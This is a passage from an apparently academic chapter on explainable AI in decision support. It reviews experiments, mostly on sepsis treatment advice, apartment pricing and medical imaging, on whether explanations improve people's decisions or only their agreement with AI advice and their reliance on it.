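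- agreement: how often people choose what the model recommends
- prediction: how well people can tell what the model will output in a new case
- decision quality: how good people's final choices are

Operators and patients ultimately care about decision quality, but it is often the hardest of the four to measure, and improving one of the other three doesn't guarantee better decisions.

### When more agreement helps

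Suppose the robot recommends either delivering or waiting, and one of the two is right. Let $p$ be the share of its recommendations that are right, $a_R$ the share of right recommendations that the operator follows, and $a_W$ the share of wrong ones that the operator follows. The operator's share of right decisions is then

$$A = p\,a_R + (1-p)(1-a_W)$$

If the robot is right 80 percent of the time, and the operator follows 70 percent of its right recommendations and 50 percent of its wrong ones, 66 percent of the decisions are right. An explanation that makes every recommendation more persuasive, raising both rates of agreement by 10 points, increases the share of right decisions to 72 percent. But in difficult cases where the robot is right only 40 percent of the time, the same explanation lowers the share from 58 to 56 percent. In general, if the robot is right with probability $p$, raising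 both rates by $\Delta$ changes this share by $\Delta(2p-1)$, which is a loss whenever the robot is wrong more often than right.

Even in the favourable case, the explanation hasn't helped the operator tell good advice from bad, and following every recommendation would have given 80 percent. A better explanation would raise $a_R$ and lower $a_W$. Researchers call following wrong advice *overreliance*. If an experiment reports only how often people agree with the advice, readers can't distinguish overreliance from a real improvement.

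### Sepsis advice with and without an explanation

The experiments most relevant to value estimates use the AI Clinician, which recommends the doses with the highest estimated value. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) asked 86 intensive-care doctors to each prescribe fluids and vasopressors for 16 patients. For each patient, the doctors saw either no advice, the doses other doctors had prescribed, the AI's doses, or the AI's doses with a chart of the most important inputs.

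The AI's advice alone shifted the fluid dose by an average of 90 millilitres per hour from what doctors without advice prescribed for the same patient, and advice with an explanation shifted it by 85. For vasopressors, the shift was the same with and without the explanation. The advice evidently influenced the doctors, but adding the explanation made no noticeable difference. Doctors who rated the explanations as more useful didn't follow the explained advice more closely, and several doctors commented that the listed inputs didn't seem physiologically plausible.

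The shifts include movement in either direction, and nobody knows the best doses for these patients, so the experiment doesn't show whether the explanation made the prescriptions better or worse. It shows only that the explanation didn't add to the advice's influence.

*Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* describes an experiment in which 24 intensive-care clinicians used a reconstructed AI Clinician. Each treated four patients for whom the system's advice differed from what doctors had most often done. They saw no advice for the first patient, the advice alone for the second, and the advice with a SHAP chart for the third. For the fourth, they saw the advice with a chart of the estimated values of five treatments, coloured by how often doctors had given each one.

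Compared with plain advice, the SHAP chart raised the clinicians' ratings of the AI's usefulness by 0.83 points on a seven-point scale, and their ratings of how much the AI increased their confidence by 1.08 points. Their choices hardly changed: they chose the AI's treatment about 42 percent of the time with every version of the advice, and 33 percent of the time with no advice. Each percentage comes from only 24 decisions, so the experiment could easily have missed a difference of 20 percentage points. The fixed order also makes it hard to separate the effect of each chart from the effect of practice.

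The SHAP chart had a more basic weakness, because it showed which measurements had put the patient in one of the AI Clinician's 750 states but not why the recommended treatment had the highest value there. One clinician rejected the advice because they couldn't see why a low level of urea in the blood would favour fluids over vasopressors. Answering that would require explaining the difference between the two treatments' action values, and the chart gave no information about it.

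The clinicians' comments also show that a simple count of agreement leaves out a lot. Seven ignored the AI, three either accepted or rejected its advice as a whole, and two accepted at least part of it every time. The other twelve "negotiated", for example by accepting the advice on fluids but not on vasopressors, or by agreeing with a treatment but postponing it.

### Do explanations protect people from bad advice?

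Supporters of explanations often hope that doctors will recognise dangerous advice if they see the reasons for it. Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) examined this in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, using a simulated hospital ward with a mannequin, working monitors and a researcher playing the nurse. Thirty-eight intensive-care doctors each treated six patients. The researchers invented all the AI's advice and made two of the six recommendations unsafe.

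The doctors saw four explanations alongside each recommendation. The first described in words how far the action value of the recommended treatment exceeded those of the alternatives. The others gave the predicted change in short-term mortality, the five most important inputs, and the three most influential training examples.

The doctors said they would stop 83 percent of the unsafe recommendations from being carried out, and 29 percent of the safe ones. The figure in the paper's abstract, 92 percent of clinicians rejecting unsafe advice, includes doctors who only asked for a second opinion. This is a good result for human oversight, but it doesn't show that the explanations helped, because every doctor saw them. The unsafe doses were also extreme. One recommendation was to increase vasopressors sharply for a patient whose blood pressure was already high, which a doctor can reject without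 any explanation. A treatment whose estimated value is 2 points too high would be much harder to spot.

Eye tracking gives some indication of whether the doctors used the explanations. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024), 19 doctors looked at the AI's screen more often when its advice was unsafe, with an average of 962 fixations compared with 704 when it was safe. They fixated on the explanations an average of 94 times when the advice was unsafe and 75 times when it was safe. This was not a clear difference, though the sample was too small to rule one out. The doctors seem to have examined the unsafe recommendation much more than the reasons for it. How useful they said an explanation was didn't predict how much they looked at it.

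Other medical experiments have had similar results. Festor and colleagues report that in medical imaging, explanations did not help physicians identify biased models. Nagendran and colleagues (2023) describe a study in which explanations did not protect clinicians from deliberately poor recommendations about psychiatric medication.

### Improving on the advice

A person can also benefit from advice without accepting it. Sivaraman and colleagues tested this with 228 American critical-care physicians, who chose treatments for up to six complex sepsis patients. A panel of five experts had already rated every possible treatment. Each physician saw one of three kinds of advice, all based on estimated death rates among similar patients, and also chose a treatment for one patient without advice.

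| Advice | Physicians chose a top-rated treatment | Expected if they had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Physicians who saw a single recommendation did much better than the recommendation itself. They chose the recommended treatment more often than unaided physicians did, by about the same amount whether the advice was good or poor, which suggests some overreliance. But when the advice was poor, many chose a treatment similar to the recommended one, for example by keeping its fluid dose and changing the vasopressors. These similar treatments were top-rated far more often than less similar ones.

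Seven physicians wrote that the advice had made them think harder about the patient. By contrast, some who saw several options were frustrated by conflicting suggestions. Sivaraman and colleagues suggest that a single recommendation left physicians more attention for the patient. This is plausible, but seven is a small number, and although a single recommendation had a statistically significant advantage over a list of options to avoid, its advantage over no advice was not significant.

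The experiment compared ways of presenting advice, but no group saw the same recommendation with an explanation. It is still relevant to explanations because it shows that extra information can draw attention away from the case. None of these sepsis experiments compared the quality of decisions with and without an explanation, which is the most important comparison for value-based treatment advice.

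### A model simple enough to read

The sepsis results might be disappointing because the explanations were poor. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) avoided this problem by using models that need no post-hoc explanation. In four experiments with 3,800 people, participants estimated apartment prices with the help of a linear formula. Some saw the formula and others saw only its predictions. One version of the formula used two features and another used eight, but both gave the same rounded predictions for ordinary apartments.

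The two-feature formula added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. People who saw it were better at predicting the model's output than people in any other group. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw only the output of the eight-feature model. In the first experiment, they rated their confidence in the model a quarter of a point higher on a five-point scale, but this didn't affect their estimates.

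For ordinary apartments, people who saw a model's predictions made smaller errors than people who didn't, but they would have done better still by copying the predictions.

The researchers also included apartments that the model overpriced, such as one with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula added $700,000 for the two extra bathrooms, although few buyers would pay that much for them. In the first two experiments, people who could see the formula corrected the price less than people who saw only the output, even though seeing it might have helped them notice the mistake.

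Two reasons seem likely. People who saw the formula had more numbers to read, so they may have overlooked the odd layout. They had also just used the formula to work out what the model would predict, which may have fixed a high price in their minds. People who couldn't see the formula tended to guess that the model would predict a lower price, apparently because they assumed it would allow for the odd layout. That assumption was wrong, but it may have helped them estimate the price better.

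The last two experiments support this account. When participants wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model, the formula no longer made a significant difference. In the final experiment, participants didn't have to predict the model's output, and those who saw the formula again corrected the model's mistakes less. A warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms improved the estimates and removed the disadvantage of seeing the formula.

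The participants were members of the public using a simple model to estimate prices, and experts with more at stake might behave differently. But an unfaithful explanation can't be the cause, because the participants saw the exact formula. Predicting a model's output and noticing when it is wrong are separate skills, and in these experiments a short warning helped participants notice errors more than the whole formula did.

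### Evidence from diagnosis

In diagnosis, researchers can compare a decision with a known answer. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5 percent without help, 87.7 percent with the AI's prediction, and 88.5 percent when a SmoothGrad saliency map was added. The gain after adding the map, about 7 readings out of 875, was not statistically significant. It might also have come from looking at the scans again, because the surgeons always went through the three stages in the same order.

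The review found a low risk of bias in only eight of the studies it covered, less than a sixth of them. In one of these eight, 118 people saw counterfactuals or one of two other kinds of explanation. Counterfactuals did best for understanding, trust and satisfaction, but none of these outcomes measures decision quality, and the participants weren't medical experts.

Ratings of this kind are popular because they are easy to collect, but they are a poor substitute for observing what people do. *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'* (Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues, 2018) mentions a study of news recommendations in which readers said they wanted explanations but did not open more articles when they got them.

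Some results are more favourable. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a benefit, but the study included only cases where the AI's advice was correct. In the formula above, $p$ is then 1 and $A$ equals $a_R$, so anything that makes people agree with the AI more also makes them more accurate. The result shows that explanations can reduce the rejection of good advice, but not how they affect people when the advice is bad.

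Nagendran and colleagues also describe a chest X-ray experiment by Gaube and colleagues, in which explanations improved accuracy for people who weren't specialists in the task but not for specialists. Explanations may well be more useful to people who don't already know where to look.

### When an explanation makes checking cheaper

These mixed results make more sense if we consider how much work it takes to check the advice. Suppose that a wrong recommendation from the robot wastes ten minutes, one recommendation in five is wrong, and a full check takes five minutes. Checking every time would take five minutes and save only two on average, so a sensible operator will accept the advice unchecked. If an explanation shortens the check to one minute, checking becomes worthwhile and the operator will catch the wrong recommendations. Overreliance can therefore be reasonable when checking takes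 a lot of work, and an explanation can reduce it by making the advice easier to verify.

Explanations help most when they point to evidence that settles the question. If a chess engine reports a forced checkmate and shows the moves, a player can check them on the board. A list of the most important pieces is less useful, because the player still has to find the moves.

A value estimate is harder to verify because it is a forecast. The operator learns from the attributions $(6, 4)$ that the estimate depends on a full battery and a clear path, and can check both. If the battery is flat, the robot should wait. Even if both readings are right, the estimate of 10 could be too high.

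An explanation of a forecast is therefore most useful when it points people to something they can check before they act. They might check whether the case is unusual, as in the apartment warning, or how often people have tried the recommended action in similar cases and what happened when they did. *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, a 2026 study of intensive-care clinicians, found that many questioned their first choice when they saw what their peers had done, especially if those peers agreed. Once they were open to other treatments, information about unusual features and about differences in risk between treatments helped them reconsider. The study proposes testing quantitatively whether such information improves decisions.

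Sometimes a person can obtain new evidence about the outcome. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, eleven of the 24 clinicians said they would want to examine the patient further. One said that if the AI disagreed about fluids, they would go to the bedside, raise the patient's legs and use ultrasound to decide how much to give. Such a test provides evidence about the treatment that is missing from the AI's records, though it doesn't show whether the patient will survive. If an explanation showed that the advice depended on the patient's response to fluids, the doctor would know which test to run.

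When no test is available beforehand, breaking the forecast down by time can let people check part of it soon afterwards. If the taxi with 10 units of fuel hasn't collected its passenger by the fifth step, its operator has reason to doubt the rest of the forecast and can change the plan. Several clinicians similarly preferred to give fluid and look for an effect within an hour or two, rather than commit to a treatment for four hours. Checking early protects the patient only if the early sign predicts survival well, and blood pressure may not.
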